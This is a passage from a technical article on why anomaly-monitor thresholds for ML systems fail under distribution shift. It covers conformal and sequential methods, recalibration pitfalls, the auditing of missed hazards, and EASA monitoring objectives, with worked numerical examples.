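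The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easier to estimate but still needs a lot of data. Even if the engineers know the old distribution exactly, they need about 18,400 independent new scores, by a standard inequality, to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. They also have to verify that the new inputs are normal, since any hazards among them would distort the result. With that many verified inputs, they could measure the new false-alarm rate directly. The bound is more useful for calculating how much a hypothetical shift could change that rate.

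### Harmless and harmful shift

A large shift need not harm the guarded model. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, express the loss of accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(r-1)\,\ell\big]$$

where ℓ is 1 if the model gets a case wrong and 0 otherwise, and r is how many times as common that case is after the shift. Cases that the model gets right contribute nothing.

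Suppose a model misreads every image with glare, which affects 10% of images, and reads all the others correctly. Its error rate doubles to 20% if glare becomes twice as common, and falls to zero if glare disappears. Both shifts have a total variation distance of 0.1, so a monitor that measured only the size of the shift could not distinguish them.

Even the full distribution of scores may not be enough to tell whether the scores are calibrated in a new setting. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which concerns language models used as judges, proves that two new settings can have identical score distributions and the same change in accuracy, yet have calibration errors of 0 and 0.5. Labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one therefore cannot guarantee calibrated grades without further assumptions.

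Nguyen and colleagues tested 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts. The guarded models were prior-fitted networks, which take a table of labelled examples as part of their input and predict new cases without retraining. Each detector examined batches of 128 inputs, with its threshold set for 5% false alarms on unshifted data. The researchers also tested their own method, CALD. It briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's own answers on the new batch while still answering familiar labelled cases correctly. If this is unusually easy, CALD raises an alarm. The share of batches that caused an alarm was:

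| Shift | Change in model's accuracy (points) | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | CALD, guarding the model TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income records | +9.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Credit defaults | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | −8.9 | 57% missed, 43% flagged | 95% | 100% |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 18% | 97% | 99% |
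| New CIFAR-10 photographs | −12.4 | 55% | 10% | 99% |

On the census records, the model became more accurate, but 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm on almost every batch. The Mahalanobis distance flagged every census batch but only 18% of the bird batches, where accuracy fell by 11.6 points. An alarm from this detector was therefore a poor guide to whether the shift had reduced accuracy.

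CALD did better overall but still raised an alarm on every bank-marketing batch. Its results may also be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset using examples of the shift, though they report similar average performance with a fixed rate. They counted a shift as harmful if it lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points, a limit set by the statistical precision of their test. A 4.5-point loss counted as benign, but it could matter a great deal in a pedestrian detector.

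### Ink on skin photographs

A change in medical images can be both harmful and hard to detect. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to separate malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without pen marks. They tested 40 detection methods on photographs with ink or colour charts next to the lesion. Purple ink reduced classification accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about 9.

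Most of the detectors worked better when the ink resembled the lesion. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black. Across ink colours, its AUROC was only weakly correlated with the loss of accuracy (r = 0.39), so the colours that reduced accuracy most were not reliably the easiest to detect.

The researchers tested the explanation on chest X-rays. They trained some classifiers on ordinary images, where the heart is bright, and others on images with the heart darkened, then added a small square to the test images. The detector used with the first group was better at finding bright squares, and the one used with the second was better at finding dark squares. What a classifier has learned to detect therefore affects which anomalies its features reveal.

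Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour changes often move the features in directions where normal images already vary widely. The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to these directions. A movement of 3 adds 9 to the squared distance if the normal standard deviation in that direction is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 3. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap between ink colours. A hospital that tested its monitor only with red ink could still greatly underestimate the miss rate.

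Earlier work on driving tried to find a safe limit on the shift itself. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, brightened and darkened recorded images from a driving simulator and measured a neural network's steering error. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 255. The network could barely follow the correct steering when every pixel was 80 levels brighter, and it failed at 120. They placed the safe limit between 40 and 80 levels.

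A monitor has no direct measure of how much brighter an image has become, so Sikar and Garcez compared the image's pixel histogram with that of a reference image. The overlap depended heavily on the images used. After brightening by 40 levels, one pair of histograms overlapped by 63% and another by only 37%. A fixed limit on the overlap would therefore stop the car after different amounts of brightening in different places.

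### Benchmarks that disagree about fog

Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag a foggy photograph of a familiar object. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the common convention that a detector should flag only semantic shift, while the classifier is expected to handle covariate shift such as fog. Full-spectrum benchmarks apply this convention by adding covariate-shifted images to the normal test set. OpenOOD v1.5 brought them into wide use in 2023, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports full-spectrum results.

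Newer tests often treat the altered images as something to detect. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines OpenOOD's covariate shifts with the BROAD benchmark and measures how well detectors flag them. *TASTE* (2026) uses 19 kinds of image damage at five strengths, along with geometric changes and adversarial images, and finds that performance varies substantially with the kind of shift. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) introduces MedOOD, a collection of 21 shifted datasets, some of which imitate physical faults in brain scans, such as blurring from head movement and stripes from a faulty radio pulse.

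The same alarm can count as a mistake on one benchmark and a success on another, and neither rule suits a safety monitor. In Guérin and colleagues' test on brightened photographs, the classifier got most of the mildest ones right and most of the brightest ones wrong. A full-spectrum benchmark would penalise a detector for rejecting any of these photographs, while a benchmark that counts every altered image as anomalous would penalise it for accepting any of them. Nguyen and colleagues' approach suits a safety monitor better because it sorts shifts by their measured effect on accuracy.

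### A guarantee that holds only in familiar conditions

The central problem with anomaly-based monitoring is that engineers install a monitor to detect unfamiliar conditions, but the guarantee on its threshold holds only in familiar ones.

A statistician could reply that every significance test works this way. The false-alarm limit applies when nothing has changed, and an alarm is evidence that something has. This is a good defence of using the score to raise an alarm. For example, if a landing pad is on fire and the score is far above the threshold, it does not matter that the reference set contained no fires.

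The defence is much weaker when the monitor raises no alarm. A low score is reassuring only if hazards would have scored higher, and the false-alarm guarantee does not show that they would. In the Gaussian example, the downward shift makes the monitor miss most hazards without raising any extra alarms. A monitor can detect one unusual input among familiar ones, but when the whole input distribution changes, the scale of its scores may change too.

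Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) openly accepted this limit in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. They built a monitor for a four-legged robot that reads gauges in offices and industrial sites. A bad view of a gauge can produce a wrong reading, and glare or blur can prevent any reading.

The monitor uses two networks that predict the next video frame. Ho and colleagues trained one on videos of successful gauge views and the other on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. Each network's score for a video is its largest prediction error on that video. If only one network's score is below its threshold, the monitor assigns the video to that network's class. If both scores are above their thresholds, it labels the video anomalous.

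Ho and colleagues set the thresholds with a conformal procedure, using 45 successful videos and 37 failures that they had held out from training. They nevertheless claimed no conformal guarantee, because they could not assume that the calibration and test videos were exchangeable. Changes in the surroundings, the operator's behaviour or the hardware could all make the thresholds out of date. They treated each threshold simply as a chosen percentile of the calibration scores. With their most reliable score, the accuracy was:

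| Threshold | Successes | Known failures | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| 95th percentile | 76% | 89% | 77% |
| Highest calibration score | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor worked well at the 90th percentile, but the best setting was clear only after the test. At the highest setting, nearly every video fell below both thresholds, so the monitor could not classify it. All the videos came from two sites over a single month, July to August 2025, so the results are not evidence of how the monitor would perform in winter or at a third site. Even if future videos were exchangeable with these, four errors in 45 successful videos would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 19%, by the Clopper–Pearson bound. The team was right not to claim a guarantee, and other teams that calibrate on a few weeks of data should not claim one either.

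### Whether a flood of alarms is warning enough

Defenders of a fixed threshold can argue that operators will notice when it fails. If normal inputs start to score higher, false alarms increase and somebody investigates. An operator would quickly notice the upward shift in the example, because 200 inputs would produce about 18 false alarms instead of the expected two.

A flood of alarms still does not show whether the shift is harmful. The census records set off most of the detectors while the model was becoming more accurate. A flood also makes each alarm less informative, since only about 1% of alarms are correct after the upward shift. If factory inspectors faced a false-alarm rate like the 34.1% that Thai and Nguyen measured on noisy pictures, they would soon ignore the monitor.

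In some systems, nobody would notice a surge in false alarms. SMIRK responds to an alarm by not braking, so the driver may not discover that the monitor has been rejecting real pedestrians until one steps into the road.

Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in the overall false-alarm rate. If 10% of normal inputs score 1 higher and the other 90% score 1 lower, that rate is 0.96%, close to the intended 1%. But the monitor would catch only 37% of hazards in the conditions where scores fell, which now produce most of its inputs.

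An operator could watch for too few alarms as well as too many, but a lack of alarms takes longer to interpret. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 300 independent normal inputs produce no alarms about 5% of the time, so a shorter run without alarms is weak evidence of a shift. Methods that track the scores can detect a shift sooner than counting alarms can, but they cannot detect the overheated tank, because its scores have not changed.

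## Correcting and monitoring a threshold while conditions change

Engineers who expect conditions to change can try to correct the threshold, or at least to find out quickly that it has failed. The original reference scores are not enough to make a correction, and the methods differ in what else they need:

| Method | What it does | What the engineer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal p-values | Corrects each input's grade | How much more common each kind of normal input has become |
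| Adaptive conformal inference | Moves the threshold | Whether recent inputs really were normal |
| Sequential tests | Raise an alarm about the whole stream | What scores looked like before the change |

### Weighted conformal p-values

Suppose engineers collected a reference set mostly on dry roads, and the car now drives mostly on wet ones. The wet images in the set should count for more and the dry ones for less. Let w(x) be the density of normal inputs at x in the new conditions divided by their density in the old ones. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, use this ratio as a weight. With the sign reversed so that higher scores mean more anomalous, and with ties counted as before, their formula is

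$$p=\frac{w(x_{\text{new}})+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s_{\text{new}}}w(x_i)}{w(x_{\text{new}})+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)}$$

If every weight is 1, the weighted formula gives the ordinary conformal p-value. In the earlier example of four scores, a normal input got a p-value of 0.25 in 64% of cases. The weighted formula gives 0.64 in those cases, so the p-value again matches how often it occurs.

For a small example, suppose that 80% of normal images used to show dry roads and 20% wet ones, and that these shares have now swapped. Dry images have a weight of 20/80 = 0.25, and wet images have a weight of 80/20 = 4. The reference set has four dry images, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one wet image with a score of 7. A new wet image scores 6:

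- The ordinary p-value is (1 + 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.33.
- The weighted p-value is (4 + 4)/(4 + 4 × 0.25 + 4) = 8/9 = 0.89.

The score looked fairly high only because the reference set had so few wet images. But the correction also makes real anomalies harder to detect. If the new wet image scored 1,000, its weighted p-value would still be 4/9 = 0.44, because a single wet reference image is very little evidence about wet roads. The effective sample size measures this loss:

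$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size here is 25/16.25, so the five reference images count as about 1.5. A set of 1,000 images in the same proportions would count as about 308.

### When the weights are only estimates

Engineers know the weights exactly if they caused the shift. Jin and Candès give the example of a bank that includes extra women in its reference set of normal transactions to balance the sexes. They also tested the method on 41,188 records of marketing calls, treating the few successful calls as outliers and making the test customers older and better educated than the reference customers. The share of false discoveries stayed under control, but the researchers knew the weights because they had created the shift.

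On a road, engineers have to estimate the weights from recent inputs. Suppose no estimate is wrong by more than a factor of λ in either direction. For a single input, the bound that Jin and Candès prove then limits the false-alarm rate to

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda^2}{1+\alpha(\lambda^2-1)}$$

If the target α is 1% and some weights are wrong by a factor of two, the rate could reach 3.9%. Errors grow faster when a test covers several inputs at once. *ConfHIT* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) tests whether a batch of computer-generated molecules contains at least one that works, and the same calculation can test a batch for outliers. The method multiplies the weights of the inputs in the batch, so if each of ten weights is 1.5 times too large, the product is 58 times too large.

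Estimating the weights can also fail without any visible sign. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied four models that flag harmful prompts sent to chatbots. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using the numbers with which each model represents a prompt (768 in the smaller models, thousands in the larger). For three of the four models, the classifier separated the two groups perfectly. It rated every old prompt as so unlike the new ones that each got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights correct nothing, but they give the highest possible effective sample size, 300 out of 300, so checking that figure alone would not have revealed the failure.

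In one test, compressing the representation to 32 numbers kept the weights from collapsing, but they still collapsed with 128. The models output sets of labels that should have included the right one 90% of the time. After the shift, one model's sets included it only 55.5% of the time, and compression to 32 numbers raised this to 88.5%. These gains do not show that the guarantee had returned, because more than the inputs had changed. All the reference prompts were harmless, and all the new ones were labelled harmful.

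A more basic problem for a safety monitor is that w(x) should describe only normal inputs, but recent inputs may include hazards. Suppose an object is 100 times as common in the recent stream as in the old data because a hazard has appeared. In the five-image example, its weight would be 100 and its p-value at least 100/105 = 0.95, whatever its score, so the correction would hide the hazard from the monitor.

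### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021. It doesn't need to know how the inputs have changed, but it needs to know when it has made a mistake. The original method adjusts the error rate of a model's prediction sets, and the same rule can adjust a monitor's false-alarm rate. The monitor raises an alarm when an input's p-value is at or below a level α_t. After each input that someone has verified as normal, the level changes to

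$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the input caused a false alarm and 0 if it did not. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.02, a false alarm lowers the level by 1.9 percentage points and a correct acceptance raises it by 0.1 points:

| Verified normal input | Level before | p-value | False alarm? | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
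| 1 | 5.0% | 0.40 | No | 5.1% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0.03 | Yes | 3.2% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 0.04 | No | 3.3% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 0.02 | Yes | 1.4% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.30 | No | 1.5% |

The third input would have caused an alarm at the original level.

The rule's guarantee follows from adding up the changes. Over T inputs, the level moves by γ times the difference between the expected number of false alarms, αT, and the actual number. But the level can never go far below 0, where alarms are impossible, or far above 1, where every input causes one. The difference therefore stays bounded, and the average false-alarm rate approaches the target:

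$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

With these settings, the average is within 4.9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 verified inputs and within 0.5 points after 10,000, regardless of how conditions change. But like the guarantee for conformal p-values, this guarantee holds even for a useless detector.

A monitor with a good average false-alarm rate can still be dangerous for a period. If it accepts 950 normal inputs and then rejects the next 50, which are also normal, its false-alarm rate is 5%. In SMIRK, those 50 could all be crops of real pedestrians from one rainy afternoon.

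The risk of missed hazards is worse. Three false alarms in a row lower the level from 5% to −0.7%. With 99 reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1%, so the monitor cannot raise another alarm, even for a burning landing pad, until 17 more inputs have passed and someone has verified them as normal.

### Feedback that a safety monitor often lacks

The rule suits forecasting, where each prediction can soon be checked against the outcome, such as the next hour's temperature. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assume that the true label arrives at every step. That assumption fails for a braking system, which receives no label after each frame showing whether the frame was fit for use.

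If operators investigate only alarms, they record false alarms, which lower the level, but never the correct acceptances that would raise it again, so the monitor eventually stops raising alarms. Checking inputs at random avoids this bias, and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) gives a guarantee for labels that arrive with a fixed probability.

Late feedback causes other problems, which *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines. If labels arrive ten inputs late, ten false alarms can occur before the first one has any effect, and together they lower the level by 19 points. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) also warns of this overshoot. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that delays do not weaken a different kind of sequential guarantee if they are unrelated to the outcomes. That condition is doubtful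 in safety work, because a crash investigation takes much longer than a routine check.

Engineers could use the rule to control the miss rate instead, but it would then update the threshold only on verified hazards. With the settings above, guaranteeing an average miss rate within five percentage points of the target takes 970 verified hazards. If one input in a thousand is a hazard, someone would have to check about 970,000 inputs to find that many.

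### Betting that the stream has changed

Sequential tests on anomaly scores can warn, without labels, that the threshold may no longer be valid, but they do not correct it. Repeating an ordinary test is the simplest approach, but false alarms accumulate. An operator who tests for a change every day at a 5% significance level should expect about 18 a year.

A conformal martingale avoids this by treating the stream as a series of bets. It starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each new p-value:

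1. Compute the conformal p-value of the new input.
2. Convert it to a payout with a formula that averages 1 if p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The formula 1/(2√p), used earlier to convert p-values to e-values, has this property.
3. Multiply the running total by the payout.
4. Raise an alarm if the total reaches 1/α.

Ville's inequality extends the false-alarm limit for a single e-value to the running total. If nothing has changed, the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitor runs. With α = 5%, the alarm level is $20:

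| p-value | Payout | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.625 | $0.63 |
| 0.25 | 1 | $0.63 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | $1.56 |
| 0.01 | 5 | $7.81 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | $19.53 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | $48.83 |

None of these inputs is extreme enough to be alarming alone, but four low p-values in a row are strong evidence of a change.

The limit requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones. Exchangeability ensures this if the test ranks each input, breaking ties at random, and then adds it to the reference set, but not if the reference set stays frozen. If the scores in a frozen set happen to be low, all later p-values will be too low, and the running total can then grow without any change in the stream. Leong tested a martingale with a frozen set and therefore presented its low false-alarm rate as a measurement, not a guarantee.

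### A braking system in simulated rain

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) applied conformal martingales to a simulated emergency-braking system. The monitored model used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car. The researchers trained it with rain set between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100. Its error averaged 0.56 metres in testing, but in one run with heavier rain the error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

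Cai and Koutsoukos note that the running total would keep rising even in familiar conditions because successive camera frames are so similar. One of their monitors therefore multiplied payouts over only the last few frames. The other used an autoencoder to generate several variants of each frame and calculated a p-value for each. Neither solution fully restores the guarantee, because the p-values in a short window are still dependent and ten variants of one frame are not independent observations. A speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed badly made the second monitor's total rise briefly.

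The monitors still worked well in simulation. The researchers ran 200 approaches, 108 with familiar rain and 92 with heavier rain. With the best settings, the window-based monitor raised no false alarms, detected the heavier rain every time and took 13 frames on average to react, or about 0.7 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels 18 metres in that time. Even if the settings had been fixed in advance, 108 runs without a false alarm would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 2.7% per run.

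In another test, painted lines on the road misled a self-driving model. The monitors detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69, so an alarm did not distinguish dangerous lines from harmless ones.

### Why the signal fades

The proof depends on the reference set growing, but that growth also weakens the signal. Suppose the set contains 1,000 scores from before a change, and every score after the change is higher than all of them. The first new input gets a p-value of about 0.001, and each new score then joins the set. After 1,000 changed inputs, the next one ranks in the top half, so its p-value could be anything up to 0.5. After 9,000, it could be anything up to 0.9. With the square-root payout, the running total tends to shrink once changed inputs make up more than about 68% of the set, so a test that has not raised an alarm by then may never raise one.

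*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, which checks whether the accuracy of a model's stated uncertainty has changed. For each prediction, PITMonitor computes the probability that the model gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. It ranks this number among all the earlier ones to get a p-value, then bets that the p-value will fall where previous p-values have been most common. Because nobody knows when a change will begin, PITMonitor divides a starting stake of one dollar among the possible starting times, with a share of 1/(t(t + 1)) for time t. The shares add up to the original stake, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most α.

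Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. PITMonitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of streams, against a target of 5%, and detected the change in all the others. Detection took an average of 77 observations for an abrupt change and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space and spread. ADWIN, an older method without a long-run guarantee, took 27 and 115 observations respectively and had a lower false-alarm rate, 0.9%. On this evidence, the guarantee slows detection considerably.

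Farran warns that a change after a long stable period is especially hard to detect, because the bets have adapted to the old pattern and the signal may fade before they adapt to the new one. Periodically resetting the record of past p-values may help. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that, under mild conditions, the p-values remain uneven as long as old inputs keep a fixed share of the data, which is a reason to preserve that share as new inputs arrive.

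PITMonitor needs the actual outcome of each prediction, so it has the same feedback problem as adaptive conformal inference. It also raises an alarm when the model's uncertainty estimates become more accurate.

### Four safety classifiers and 800 constructed shifts

Leong instead kept the reference set fixed. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a reference set of the same size. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts that mixed languages. Leong ran 800 combinations of classifier, type of change, window length and random seed.

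The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of the runs, where success meant raising an alarm after the change, none before it, and none on a separate stream of harmless prompts. Every changed stream eventually caused an alarm, so the other 13.2% of runs failed because of early or false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the monitor took an average of 39.7 prompts to raise the alarm. The average delay ranged from 24 to 94 prompts, depending on the classifier and the type of change, so a delay measured on one system does not reliably predict the delay on another.

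Leong emphasises that these figures describe changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the changed ones were mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would give the harmful prompts higher scores and set off the alarm.

The monitor also raised more false alarms when harmless inputs were more varied. When Leong tested one classifier on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm threshold on a representative sample reduced the rate to 2.6%. This is good evidence that recalibration can work when the engineer knows the new inputs are harmless.

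Rare hazards were harder to detect. In a simulation, changed prompts had to make up 20% of the stream before the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected them at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect them at 4% of the stream, but took about 930 prompts to do so. Its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless prompts was 6.6% in one experiment and close to 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

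### How recalibration can teach a monitor to accept a hazard

The main objection to updating a threshold from recent data is that the data may contain the hazard. *EcoDefender* (2025), a detector for networks of connected devices, can have this problem because it adjusts its threshold while running, using unlabeled recent scores and a fixed budget of alerts.

Suppose a monitor with such a budget always flags the highest-scoring 1% of the last 1,000 inputs. A new hazard then grows to 5% of the stream, and every hazardous input scores above the normal ones. The monitor flags ten of the 50 hazardous inputs and accepts the other 40. Its alarm rate is still 1%, so its records look normal. A fixed threshold would have produced about 60 alarms, and somebody would have investigated. This resembles the contaminated reference set described earlier, except that here the monitor's own updates let the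 contamination in.

A slow change can be even harder to notice. Suppose a camera lens deteriorates so that normal scores rise by half a standard deviation a month, and the operator resets the threshold to a 1% false-alarm rate every month. The false-alarm rate never exceeds 3.4% between resets. After six months, the original threshold would reject 75% of images, which would make the fault obvious, but the updated threshold rejects only 1%. It also catches only 1% of images of a hazard whose scores are still centred on 3, down from 75% at the start.

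Drift can also invalidate a fixed threshold, as *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) finds for cloud systems. If winter has arrived and the guarded model works well in snow, leaving the monitor unchanged only makes it less useful. But anomaly scores alone are not enough to distinguish snow from a failing lens, so recalibration must be based on other evidence that the new conditions are safe.

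### Frozen references, limits and human approval

The simplest defence is to keep the original reference set and threshold alongside the updated ones. In the lens example, the two thresholds would give different results for about three-quarters of the images by the sixth month, a clear warning. But every harmless change also makes the results differ. Leong prefers a frozen reference set for detecting shifts and recommends a rolling one for long deployments in which ordinary conditions drift, but did not compare the two under gradual drift.

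Another defence is to exclude high scores from the updates. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) describes a threshold that follows gradual drift but ignores large jumps. The method uses separate limits for raising an alarm and for excluding a score. This is useful because excluding every input that caused an alarm would remove the top of the normal range at each update and lower the threshold. For a monitor with a 1% target, the false-alarm rate would reach 10.5% after ten updates, even if nothing had changed. Excluding only the most extreme 0.1% of scores would keep it at about 1.1%. Neither limit would stop the deteriorating lens from raising the threshold, because its scores never jump.

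*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) presents AnDri, a detector that activates and deactivates normal patterns over time so that it does not gradually come to treat recurring anomalies as normal. AnDri classifies an unfamiliar pattern as a new normal pattern partly based on how often it occurs within a short period, so a hazard that suddenly became common could still pass as normal.

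Engineers can also limit the threshold's total movement from its approved value, which lets them calculate the worst case in advance. Limiting only the size of each update is not enough, since the lens moved the threshold by only half a standard deviation a month. If the threshold may rise by at most half a standard deviation in total, the monitor still catches at least 57% of the hazard centred on 3. But after a harmless rise of one standard deviation in the scores, the false-alarm rate would be 3.4% instead of the intended 1%.

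Beyond that limit, a person should have to approve the change. Leong similarly recommends treating alarms about benign drift as a reason for review, not for automatic action. Until the change is approved, the system has to run with extra false alarms or use its fallback more often. The reviewer needs more than a chart of rising scores. For SMIRK, they would need to see the rejected crops and the guarded model's output for them. They could then add the construction worker to the reference set and leave the cylinders out.

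## Auditing a threshold through records, official requirements and random checks

A person who has to approve a threshold, or a change to one, needs an audit as well as a certificate, because the certificate depends on assumptions, for example that the test inputs were independent samples of future conditions. An audit checks whether those assumptions hold, using the system's records or freshly verified cases, and the auditor must be able to reject the threshold. Suppose a team certifies a false-alarm rate of at most 1% from 299 normal inputs that raised no alarm. If all 299 inputs are frames from a single drive, the test is almost no evidence about other drives. An auditor can discover this only by checking where the frames came from, since repeating the arithmetic would give the same answer.

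### What an auditor needs to see

Many of the ways in which a threshold can fail leave traces, provided that somebody kept the right records:

| Record | Question for the auditor | A failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the reference set | Who collected the inputs, where and when, and who confirmed that they were normal? | Hidden anomalies that raised the threshold |
| Unit of sampling | Are the independent cases frames, drives, people or products? | A million frames from ten drives |
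| Target error rate, with its date | Did the team fix the target before seeing the results? | A looser limit chosen to fit the results |
| Every change to the threshold | Who changed it, and on what evidence? | Monthly updates that hide a failing lens |
| The score of every input | Have the scores moved since calibration? | A fall in scores that makes alarms rarer |
| Outcomes of alarms and of non-alarms | How often was the monitor wrong in each direction? | Missed hazards |

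SMIRK shows why the target needs a date. Its rate of repeated misses was within the 3% limit used in the published tests but above the 1% limit in the written requirement. An auditor needs the requirement as well as the test results, which alone would lead them to pass the system without asking who changed the limit and why.

The log should include the scores of accepted inputs, even if nobody looks at those inputs. An auditor needs these scores to work out how many alarms a lower threshold would have raised and to compare this month's scores with the reference scores.

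### Why reviewing alarms cannot reveal misses

Operators tend to investigate only alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 inputs and flags 1,000, and reviewers find that 90 of the flagged inputs were unfit. They know that 9% of the alarms were correct, but they can't calculate the miss rate because nobody examined the other 99,000 inputs. The alarm records would be the same whether 10 of those inputs were unfit, in which case the monitor missed 10% of all unfit inputs, or 810 were, in which case it missed 90%.

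The remedy is to check a random sample of the accepted inputs. If the reviewers find no unfit inputs in the sample, they can say the following with 95% confidence:

| Accepted inputs checked | Unfit inputs that could remain undetected | Highest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | about 990 | 92% |
| 2,995 | about 97 | 52% |
| about 23,600 | 10 | 10% |

Unfit inputs are so rare here that a useful upper bound on the miss rate requires checking nearly a quarter of the inputs the monitor accepted. Bounding the share of accepted inputs that are unfit takes far fewer checks. The smallest sample in the table gives an upper bound of 1% on that share.

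Auditors can use their time better by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where they expect more misses, as long as they record each input's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. They still need to check some inputs at the bottom of the scale, because an image from a covered lens can have a very low score.

Random checks of recorded data also remain valid when neighbouring frames are nearly identical, because the auditor draws the frames at random. Such similarity weakens certificates. The ten one-hour drives in the earlier example contain 1,080,000 frames. If an auditor draws 299 of them at random and finds no error by the monitor, then with 95% confidence the monitor was wrong on at most about 1% of all the recorded frames. This result covers only those ten drives, not future ones.

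### What EASA asks developers to monitor and record

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance in anticipation of future rules, although EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. Six of its numbered objectives concern monitoring and records:

| Objective | What the developer should provide |
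|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of the level of confidence in the model's output |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of whether inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitoring of whether confidence stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results of the monitoring under EXP-05, EXP-06 and EXP-07 |
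| EXP-09 | A way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

Range and distribution need different checks. In the German drone flights, altitude, speed and camera angle were compared with fixed limits to check their range. A drone that always flew at 49 metres would pass the altitude limit of 50 metres, even if the developers had collected most of their data at 30 metres. Comparing whole batches, as in SafeML, would detect the difference. An anomaly score can help with single inputs, for instance when the speed and camera angle are each ordinary but do not normally occur together. EXP-05 leaves the choice of method to the developer.

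EASA staff and engineers from Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, gave the reason for such monitoring in an earlier joint project. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), calls a fit between the inputs and the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. This fit does not guarantee performance by itself, though, since the European traffic sign that the model failed to learn would also fit the distribution.

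EASA also says the records should be detailed enough to establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around it, and to follow trends over long periods. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. An auditor could therefore draw a random sample from the whole log, including inputs that raised no alarm. One use EASA mentions is checking whether inputs in service have drifted from the original assumptions about the ODD.

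These six objectives call for records of inputs, outputs and monitoring results, but none calls for verifying a random sample of accepted inputs. A developer could meet all six without estimating how many unfit inputs the monitor accepts in service.

### Where the aviation rules stand in late 2026

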